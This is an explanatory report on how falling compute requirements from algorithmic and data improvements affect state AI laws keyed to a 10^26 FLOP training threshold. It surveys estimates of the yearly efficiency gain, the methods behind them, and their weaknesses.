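# Algorithmic efficiency gains in AI training and the future of compute-based AI laws

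## Training compute, algorithmic efficiency and the 10^26 threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It has grown steeply since about 2010, along with the abilities of AI models, and governments have begun to use it to decide which models need oversight. California, New York and Illinois each apply their rules on the most advanced AI to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The three statutes share a core template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

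The threshold is a fixed number, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling because researchers find better training methods and better data. How this affects a law based on the threshold may depend on whether the requirement shrinks several-fold each year or drops all at once by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000.

### What training compute measures

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts little by little as the model processes data. Each arithmetic step in this process is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, and is easily confused with a computer's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20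 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to perform 10^26 FLOP. In practice they would need longer, because real training runs never reach a chip's full rated speed.

Developers have traditionally spent most training compute on pre-training, the first large pass over text and other data. Post-training includes fine-tuning on narrower material and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 percent of pre-training compute and advised regulators not to count it. Three state laws, in nearly identical wording, add later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original run: *California SB 53* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a public database of AI laws; New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence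 Safety Measures Act*. Whether to count post-training matters more than it did in 2024, because a growing share of recent improvement has come from it.

The link between compute and ability is empirical. With more compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, and the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts that data, falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that this pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. It estimates that compute for the largest models is growing about 5x a year and that the largest runs have likely passed 10^26 FLOP. *AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress".

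The scaling curves may not continue, and a lower loss does not make a model proportionally more useful. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, as Bengio and colleagues note, it had improved about as much as scaling laws predict. Its successor, GPT-5, probably took less compute to train and does better on a range of standard tests.

### Why lawmakers chose it

A regulator who wants to examine dangerous models before the public uses them needs a way to identify them early. Tests of dangerous abilities would measure the danger more directly, but they require a finished model, and the number of users becomes clear only after release. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, using the model's design and the quantity of data, and they plan large runs closely because they are so expensive. According to Heim and Koessler, knowing the compute in advance lets a developer have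 strong security in place during the run, when a thief might already want the model.

Heim and Koessler list other advantages of compute. It is a single number that is easy to calculate, and a company that rents out chips can check it without seeing the developer's data or code. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold spares startups and universities. They estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in chip rental and 10^25 about $7 million, using an hourly price they admit is optimistic. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, made a similar case in a California Legislature bill analysis, saying that companies at 10^26 "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their most advanced models.

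California's expert working group had already warned against thresholds based on characteristics of the developer, such as employee headcount, and suggested that training compute may be the "most attractive option" (Inside Global Tech, *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation*, 2025). SB 53, according to the text in AGORA, requires a state department that recommends changes to the definitions to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

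Compute is only an indirect sign of risk, though. It correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a very crude proxy and want regulators to use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve closer study.

Heim and Koessler's argument that developers cannot easily dodge the threshold also assumes a given architecture and training algorithm, in which case a developer who cuts compute gets a worse model. A developer with a better algorithm can cut compute without making the model worse. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than circumvention, which seems right as a description of motive, but a model below the threshold is outside the law regardless of motive. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which also preferred compute thresholds to developer-level ones in 2025,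 accepted that any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete" and wanted definitions that officials can update quickly.

### Efficiency as a shifted curve

The algorithmic efficiency gain from a better training method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach any given level of capability. On a graph of capability against training compute, where each step to the right means ten times more compute, models of the same kind trained with more compute form a rising line. A better method, such as a way of filtering poor text out of the training data, shifts the whole line to the left by that factor.

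An essay in an Epoch AI newsletter explains the idea this way and adds that "algorithmic" is something of a misnomer, since better data may account for most of the gain. This report uses the term to cover gains from both better algorithms and better data. To compare two particular methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a result divided by the compute the new method needs to reach the same result.

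*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes an example from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. An innovation worth a factor of two lets a developer score 40 percent on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60 percent for $50 million instead of $100 million. The factor is the same at both budgets in this example, but real innovations can also be scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows or shrinks with the amount of training compute. A single factor describes a scale-dependent innovation only at a stated budget.

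Effective compute combines the gain with the operations a developer actually uses:

effective compute = efficiency gain × actual training compute

Suppose training methods have become ten times as efficient since some base year. A model trained today with 10^25 FLOP then has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP, because a developer in the base year would have needed that much to match it. The state laws count actual operations, so today's model is at a tenth of their threshold, while a base-year model with the same abilities would be right at it. Heim and Koessler accept that effective compute would be a better proxy for risk, but it is much harder to measure because it requires an agreed figure for the efficiency gain.

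*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both how much less compute is needed to reach a given capability as algorithms improve and how much more capability a given compute budget yields. The first estimate is more useful to a regulator worried about a particular ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, while the second is more relevant to what the leading companies will build next.

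### Converting between yearly factors and halving times

Researchers report the speed of algorithmic efficiency gains in several units. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year, it falls by log10(*g*) orders of magnitude a year and halves every 12 × log10(2) ÷ log10(*g*) months. A factor of 3 a year is about 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, or a halving every 7.6 months.

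| Yearly factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Halving time | Time to a total of 10,000x | Time to a total of 100,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.30 | 12 months | 13.3 years | 16.6 years |
| 3x | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 8.4 years | 10.5 years |
| 6x | 0.78 | 4.6 months | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |
| 10x | 1.00 | 3.6 months | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |
| 60x | 1.78 | 2.0 months | 2.2 years | 2.8 years |

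Some researchers instead report a doubling time for effective compute, which measures the same progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if each year's innovations halve the compute needed for some level of performance, effective compute doubles every 12 months. The familiar figure of "3x a year" comes from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). It rounds up the 2.7x a year implied by the paper's median doubling time of 8.4 months.

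Small differences in orders of magnitude per year compound quickly. At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 1.76 orders of magnitude a year by one of its methods, or nearly 60×. If that rate held for three years, it would cut the required compute about 190,000-fold, while a rate of about 2.7× a year would cut it about 20-fold.

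### Operations, training costs and prices

A report that AI has become a hundred times cheaper may refer to the FLOP needed to reach a given capability, the dollar cost of a training run, or the price of using a finished model. Only the number of FLOP is directly relevant to a 10^26 threshold.

The dollar cost of training also depends on the chips. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips, or about 1.4x a year. Combined with a 3x annual efficiency gain, this would make it about 4.2x cheaper each year to train a model to a fixed capability. Cheaper chips let more developers afford training runs above the 10^26 threshold, while better algorithms bring the compute needed for a given capability below it.

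Training costs can fall much further than the FLOP required, as an example from Byrnes shows. OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. Nanochat, a recent project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, getting more work out of the same chips 2.5x, better learning algorithms 5x and better data 8x. Only the last two reduce the number of operations, so by this estimate the FLOP requirement fell by 5 × 8, or 40 times. Although the breakdown is uncertain, treating the whole 600x as an algorithmic efficiency gain would greatly overstate that gain.

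The price of using a model is an even less direct measure of training efficiency. Customers usually pay by the token, a word or a fragment of one, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that token prices at fixed performance may be falling by 10 to 1,000 times a year. These prices depend partly on competition between sellers and on the size of the model. Through distillation, developers train a small model that is cheap to run on the outputs of a stronger one. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason that running a model of fixed quality keeps getting cheaper. If so, the low price depends on an earlier and much larger training run, whose FLOP are not counted in the small model's total.

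Developers can also shift computation from training to use. Reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, do better on hard problems when they use more compute to answer. Two models with equal training compute can therefore differ considerably in capability and in cost per answer.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The remaining distinction is between catch-up progress and progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can observe it fairly directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Progress at the frontier is the increase in the best achievable capability that comes from better methods, for a given growth in compute. It is harder to measure because researchers have to estimate how an old method would have performed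 on a compute budget that nobody gave it at the time. They usually do this by training a series of smaller models with the old method and extrapolating.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives reasons why algorithmic progress can move at different speeds for followers and at the frontier. A follower can distil the leader's model or use it to generate training data. The follower also knows that the goal is attainable and may know something about how the leader reached it. At the frontier, however, extra compute may bring diminishing returns, which would make better algorithms matter more there.

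A law with a fixed compute threshold can continue to cover the leading companies while missing those that reproduce their earlier work. Suppose that the best model of some year takes 10^27 FLOP to train, and that catch-up progress cuts the compute needed to match it by 10x a year. Two years later a competitor can match that model with 10^25 FLOP, well below the 10^26 threshold. The company that built the original may still be covered, since it can keep its compute budget and use the efficiency gain to train a better model. Leading companies have done this, increasing the compute for their largest runs by about 5x a year while efficiency also improved. The California legislature anticipated the problem in SB 53, which finds that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that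 time".

That finding means a legislature could still respond, which is easier if the change is slow. Heim and Koessler did not expect the link between compute and risk to break abruptly. If it did, and the compute needed to match a 10^27 FLOP model suddenly fell by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000, matching it would take 10^23 or 10^22 FLOP. That much computing would cost about $70,000 or $7,000 at the chip prices they assumed in 2024.

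## Estimates from the record of published models

Most estimates of the yearly efficiency gain are based on models that developers have already released. Release dates are easy to find, but good figures for training compute and capability are scarce. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the different ways researchers compensate for this.

Researchers can turn such a record into a rate in two ways. They can write an equation that relates capability to compute and date, fit it to many models at once, and take the rate from the part that depends on date. Or they can fix a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how quickly the required compute fell. Anson Ho, who worked on several of the estimates, calls these the "fancy statistics" and "lines on a graph" approaches in a February 2026 essay for the Epoch AI newsletter.

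### Adding time to a scaling law

The earliest estimates concerned image recognition. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt popular open-source image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, by then took 44 times less compute. Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted an equation to published computer vision results and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months.

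*Algorithmic progress in language models*, which recounts both results, applied the statistical method to text. Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, had all the information the method requires. They measured capability by how well each model predicts text from Wikipedia and from the Penn Treebank, a much older collection. These tests are narrow, but researchers have used them for so long that models a decade apart can be compared.

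The equation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researcher fits. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. Nothing in this law refers to the date, so Ho and colleagues added a factor to each term that decays with the year of publication, Y, counted from a reference year Y0:

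L = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−r(Y − Y0)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−s(Y − Y0))

If r and s are positive, models trained later reach a lower loss with the same number of parameters and the same amount of data. A year of progress lowers the loss as much as multiplying the parameters by e^(r/α) and the data by e^(s/β) would. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the yearly efficiency gain is the product of those two factors. If both factors are 1.64, for instance, the compute needed to reach a given loss falls each year by a factor of 1.64 × 1.64, or about 2.7.

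The team fitted about 90 versions of this equation and tested them by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. Their preferred version omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from their data, and explains about 91 percent of the variation in the left-out results. It gives the 8.4-month halving time behind the familiar "3x a year", with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to gains of 1.8x to 6.3x a year.

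That interval holds only if the preferred equation is the right one. When the team pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the median hardly moved, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. The short end corresponds to a gain of about 250x a year. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, later found an error in the code, but it had little effect. A recalculation on updated data left the headline estimate at 3x a year but widened its 95 percent interval to between 1.5x and 64x, according to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, though people who quote the 3x figure rarely include that interval.

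Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so their effects on the loss are hard to separate with the equation. The equation also combines gains from better data with gains from better use of the same data, though this matters less for a compute threshold, since both reduce the operations needed. The figure covers only pre-training, and only up to 2023.

Compounding the rate over many years is risky too. From 2014 to 2023 it gives a total gain of about 22,000x, but the dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000x reduction in compute, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with a huge amount of compute that later developers could reduce. Ho and colleagues also warn that some innovations work only at certain scales, and they do not regard their result as compelling evidence that a tiny model with every modern improvement could match a very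 large one.

### From test scores to a common scale

How well a model predicts Wikipedia text is a poor guide to whether it can write software or answer biology questions. Benchmarks, the standard tests of such abilities, are a better guide, but each one is useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Measuring progress over a longer period therefore requires linking old tests to new ones.

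*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. Ho and a second group of colleagues gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent on it, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. The original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The capability of the best available models rose by about 0.55 units a year.

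To separate algorithms from compute, the paper assumes a simple relation:

C = k × log F + b

C is a model's capability, F its training compute in FLOP, and log the natural logarithm. The constant k is the return to compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated k inside families of models that Meta trained with one recipe at several sizes, because differences within a family should come from compute alone. Three families were usable, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among models at the frontier of capability. They then converted that rise into compute:

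yearly gain = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The main estimate is 6x a year, but it depends heavily on k, because k is in the exponent. When k is low, extra compute adds little capability, so matching the improvement from better methods would have taken much more compute. Llama 2 models, with a k of 0.20, imply a gain of 4x, while Llama 3.1 models, with a k of 0.12, imply 20x. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Across the model families, their estimates range from 1x, which would mean no progress, to 50x.

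The paper's other calculations vary about as much. The main estimate excludes the distilled models that outsiders can identify, and including them gives about 5x. Estimating k from every model with a compute figure, rather than from the Llama families, gives 2.7x, with a 95 percent interval of 1.1x to 6.5x. That version probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, and the calculation attributes some of the gains from methods to compute. An ordinary least-squares regression, which estimates the return to compute and the effect of time in one step, gives 20x, with an interval of 7x to 40x. These figures all come from one team working mostly with one collection of test scores. They differ mainly because they rest on different estimates of how much capability more compute would have added without new ideas.

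A third statistical estimate comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric developed by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. They model time horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms. Ho's essay lists the resulting yearly gain as 3x, with a 95 percent interval of 2x to 40x.

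In Whitfill and colleagues' model, unlike the others, spending on compute itself produces algorithmic progress, for example by giving researchers more computing power for experiments. A slowdown in compute would therefore also slow algorithmic progress. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, they find that models would reach a one-month time horizon at 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. If they are right, the yearly gain is partly a result of rapid spending, and projections that treat it as a fixed property of the technology are unreliable.

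### Lines through the cheapest models

The second approach needs no theory of how capability depends on compute. Suppose a developer is the first to reach some benchmark score, in January 2024, with 10^25 FLOP. Another model reaches it in July 2024 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third in January 2025 with 10^24, and a fourth in March 2025 with 3 × 10^24. The researcher drops the fourth, because it did not set a new low, and plots the logarithm of compute against date for the other three. The best-fitting line falls by one order of magnitude in a year, so the estimated efficiency gain is 10x a year.

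Now suppose the first developer had been wasteful and used 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two later models are unchanged, but the line now falls by 1.7 orders of magnitude a year and the estimate becomes 50x. With only three points, one wasteful training run can change the estimate fivefold.

Short intervals between models distort the estimates even more. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. That rate is meaningless because the gap reflects differences in the two companies' methods and use of compute, rather than one month of algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses this example to caution readers about its own check by direct observation, which fitted lines at ten levels of capability. The yearly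 gains ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x, and Ho and colleagues considered the method too unreliable for their main result.

Aaron Scher disagreed, and centred *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025) on the same kind of line. Scher argued that the supposedly better method relies on only 12 Llama models at its crucial step, fewer than the lines do. Scher also saw no reason to exclude distilled models, since distillation is one way followers catch up.

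The post pairs Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. Scher set a threshold at every fifth point on the index and, for each one, fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. Twelve thresholds had at least two such models. The shallowest line implies a gain of 2.1x a year and the steepest nearly 30,000x. The median line gives 16x. A weighted mean of the slopes, with more weight on thresholds with more data and none on the three highest, gives 57x, rounded to 60x in the title.

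The median is the better summary here because the weighted mean depends heavily on the 30,000x line. That line is for the 45-point threshold, where the whole record covers less than seven months. Removing that threshold and keeping Scher's other weights lowers the weighted mean from 57x to about 25x, while the median stays at about 16x. Scher also tried removing individual models and found that most of the lines stayed steep, so the fast rate does not depend on one unusual model.

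As a sanity check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests. This is equivalent to a training efficiency gain of about 40x a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, producing so many more tokens that it costs more to run than the older one, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets part of the saving in training.

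Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 200x.

### Weaknesses in the record

All of these figures depend on how much compute each model used, which developers often do not publish. Outsiders estimate it from clues such as model size and the amount of training data. When a scaling law is fitted to the models, overestimates and underestimates may partly cancel out. A line through the models that seem to have used the least compute is more vulnerable to error, because a model is more likely to be included if its compute is underestimated. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200x a year, but Scher traced this result to a couple of models whose compute was listed as far too low in Epoch AI's database.

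Missing models can also distort a line. The dataset behind Scher's post lacks a compute estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo and includes few other weak early models. GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on the index, therefore appears as the first model to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, although a model trained with much less compute had probably passed the lowest of those thresholds earlier. The lines for those thresholds start too high and fall too steeply. Scher partly offset this by giving less weight to the thresholds at 5, 10 and 15 points.

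Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its score faster than its usefulness and makes the efficiency gain look larger than it is. Ho and colleagues looked for this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by comparing each model's capability on benchmarks that leading companies advertise with its capability on ones they do not report. Capability was only 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison used 19 benchmarks, all from 2024 or later, and a company can train for a type of task without reporting a score on the test.

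The criticism that troubles Ho most concerns differences between companies. A model in which efficiency depends only on the date implies that all laboratories are equally efficient at any given time, which is plainly false. This error could bias estimates of algorithmic progress in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most compute, the model attributes gains from their methods to compute, and the estimate is too low. If weaker laboratories use extra compute to make up for poor methods, compute looks less useful than it is, and the estimate is too high. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho reports Whitfill's argument that true growth could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's papers estimated, and calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

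Differences between companies also distort trend lines drawn through the models that used the least compute. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a week after xAI's Grok 3, with similar capability and much lower estimated compute. As Scher notes, nobody made a tenfold algorithmic advance in that week. For the state laws, though, a gap between companies can matter as much as a real advance. If the first company to reach a dangerous capability is inefficient, more efficient competitors may match it with far less compute almost at once. Models with that capability would then quickly fall below the legal threshold, even though no method had improved. This drop happens only once, so a regulator who treated it as a yearly rate would wrongly expect it to repeat.

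Post-training is the largest gap in the data, because almost no developer publishes how much compute it spends there. The 2024 estimate avoids the problem by covering only pre-training, so it leaves out whatever reasoning training and better fine-tuning have added since. Estimates from benchmark scores include the benefit of post-training but usually not its compute, which makes recent models look more efficient than they are. Scher believes that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of models in the dataset, and that counting it would change little. That is plausible for models up to mid-2025, with known exceptions such as Grok 4. The argument weakens as developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning, which the state laws count.

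### Is the gain still a single-digit multiple?

In a February 2026 essay, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves about 10x a year once all training compute is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x, though Ho admits the answer might change from day to day. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's page on the subject, *AI software progress*, gives no yearly rate, and Ho's is the latest general estimate among the work it lists.

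| Source | Evidence | Method | Yearly gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 231 language models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time term | 3x | 1.5x–64x (95%, revised) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks on one scale | Return to compute taken from Llama families | 6x | 1x–50x across families |
| Same paper | Same scale | Least-squares regression | 20x | 7x–40x (95%) |
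| Same paper | Ten levels of capability | Lines through the cheapest models | 10x (median) | 2x–400x across levels |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | Statistical model | 3x | 2x–40x (95%) |
| Scher | Models from 2023–2025 | Lines through the cheapest models | 16x (median), 57x (weighted mean) | 2x–200x (80%, around an overall guess of 20x) |
| Ho's essay | The estimates above and case studies | Judgement | 10x | 2x–50x (80%) |

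The studies suggest that catch-up progress in recent years has been roughly tenfold a year, and possibly anywhere from twofold to fiftyfold. Most estimates that use recent models and include at least part of the benefit of post-training have central values between 6x and 20x. The evidence does not exclude a lower rate. Whitfill and colleagues get 3x from data that run to 2025, and the Rosetta Stone paper gets about the same when it takes the return to compute from all models. Every interval in the table includes some single-digit values. "A single-digit multiple" is probably too low for recent catch-up progress, though it was a fair summary of the evidence in 2024 and may still be right for pre-training.

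The different methods all point to rapid progress, which Ho finds reassuring, but the seven estimates are less independent than their number suggests. Ho is an author of four and the judge in a fifth, and Scher's lines use Epoch AI's compute figures. A systematic error in those figures would affect several estimates together.

It is also unclear whether progress has accelerated or researchers have merely begun to count more of it. Ho thinks it may have accelerated since the rise of post-training. The 2024 study tested for a change of pace in earlier years and found a pronounced one only when it split the data at 2017, but it included too few models to detect a modest change.

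The uncertainty has practical consequences for a fixed threshold. If a capability first requires 10^27 FLOP, the requirement falls to 10^26 in more than three years at an efficiency gain of 2x a year, in one year at 10x, and in about seven months at 50x. A legislature that meets every year has several chances to respond at the slowest rate, but may have none at the fastest.

### What falling prices measure

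Estimates based on the price of using a model draw on better data, because companies publish their prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues collected prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks, which includes the extra tokens that reasoning models produce. They estimated how the price of a given score changed over time, using the models that offered the best combination of score and price when they were released. On tests of science and mathematics, the price fell by 5x to 10x a year on average, but the rate varied widely. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the price fell by 31x a year for the highest band of scores and by only 1.7x for the lowest.

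Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the algorithmic part. They restricted the data to open-weight models, which anyone may download and host, reasoning that competition between hosts leaves little room for profit. They also divided out the falling price of hardware, which left a gain of about 3x a year. Byrnes compares this result, a halving time of about 7½ months, with the 2024 estimate for training (about 8 months) and one from Anthropic's chief executive (about 6 months). The match is less informative than it looks, because the 3x from prices is for the operations needed to run a model, not to train one as in the 2024 study.

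Roodman and Bye (2026) report a more recent and higher figure in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks and found that the price of a given score has been falling by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13x a year. In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 could reach 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did the same for 0.04 cents, which they calculate as a 725-fold drop.

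Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls 75x a year at first, but only 4.7x a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium until competitors offer the same performance. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. The figures also apply only to customers who always switch to the cheapest model. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report on the study, points out that real users do not switch every time a new model appears, so they save less.

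Even a perfect measure of the cost of running models would not show how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given quality is falling, which is the rate that matters for a training threshold. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer can train a model with half the parameters on twice the data using the same compute. The smaller model costs about half as much per token to run. If it is slightly worse than the larger one, the developer can make up the difference by training it on still more data. Customers then pay less for the same quality, even though the training run used more compute and came closer to 10^26 FLOP.

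## Experiments on individual algorithmic changes

Comparisons of published models capture the combined effect of everything that changed between releases. Researchers can isolate the effect of one change by training small models with and without it, but these experiments use far less compute than companies use to train their products.

### Reading a gain off two curves

To measure the compute-equivalent gain from an algorithmic change, experimenters train models of increasing size with the old method, then do the same with the new one. They record each model's training compute and loss, and for each method they fit a curve through the best result at each compute budget. They then pick a loss and divide the compute the old method needs to reach it by the compute the new method needs. If the old method needs 6 × 10^15 FLOP and the new one needs 10^15, the gain is 6x. An ablation instead starts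 from a modern model and removes one component at a time.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, an innovation whose gain grows with compute makes the curve steeper instead of just shifting it. Estimates from published models generally assume that the slope stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, attributes all progress to b, its term for the quality of methods and data, although better methods could instead raise k, the return to compute.

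### Taking a modern Transformer apart

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account, one innovation at a time, for the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. They started from a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer. The Transformer is the 2017 design behind today's language models. Its central mechanism, attention, relates each token directly to the others. They replaced modern components with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

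| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each attention step | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17x |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Older schedules | Under 1.05x |

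These gains are small, and they overlap. Four of the changes would together be worth 3.55x if their separate gains multiplied, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four at once, the model needed only 1.33x as much compute. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. Removing changes one by one therefore exaggerates what each contributed, and multiplying published gains overstates the total.

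The team also compared the modern Transformer with the design it replaced, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text one token at a time. At this scale, the Transformer was 7.9x as efficient. For innovations that are hard to test in tiny models, Gundlach and colleagues used estimates from other studies. These were up to 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3x for better datasets, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these estimates included, the total is less than 100x, which leaves most of the 22,000x unexplained.

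### Why the gain grows with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 11 million for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9x at about 10^15 FLOP and 29x at about 3 × 10^16. Each design follows a power law:

L = 1.9 + A / C^a

L is the loss, C the training compute, 1.9 the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and a are constants fitted for each design. The exponent a, which sets how steeply the curve falls, is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. An LSTM matches a Transformer trained with compute C when its own compute, C′, satisfies

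A_LSTM / C′^0.067 = A_Transformer / C^0.093

C′ is therefore proportional to C^(0.093 / 0.067), or about C^1.39. The gain is C′ divided by C, which is proportional to C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. Between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, the formula predicts a rise from 7.9x to about 30x, close to the measured 29x. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, it gives about 4,500x. The gain grows this way even if nobody improves the Transformer after 2017.

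The second scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of a growing budget on larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed in the Chinchilla work that parameters and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change instead of measuring it by experiment. The two rules give similar results at moderate budgets and differ more at large ones, though the gain stays below 10x up to about 10^24 FLOP.

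They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a leading 2023 model, and multiplied the parts together. In November 2026 they revised the paper and halved the total.

| | First version (2025) | Revised version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM at 10^15 FLOP | 6.3x | 7.9x |
| Transformer over LSTM at 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26x | 29x |
| LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 725x | 352x |
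| Chinchilla correction at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7x | 3.7x |
| Total gain, 2012–2023 | 6,930x | 3,360x |
| Yearly gain | 2.23x | 2.1x |

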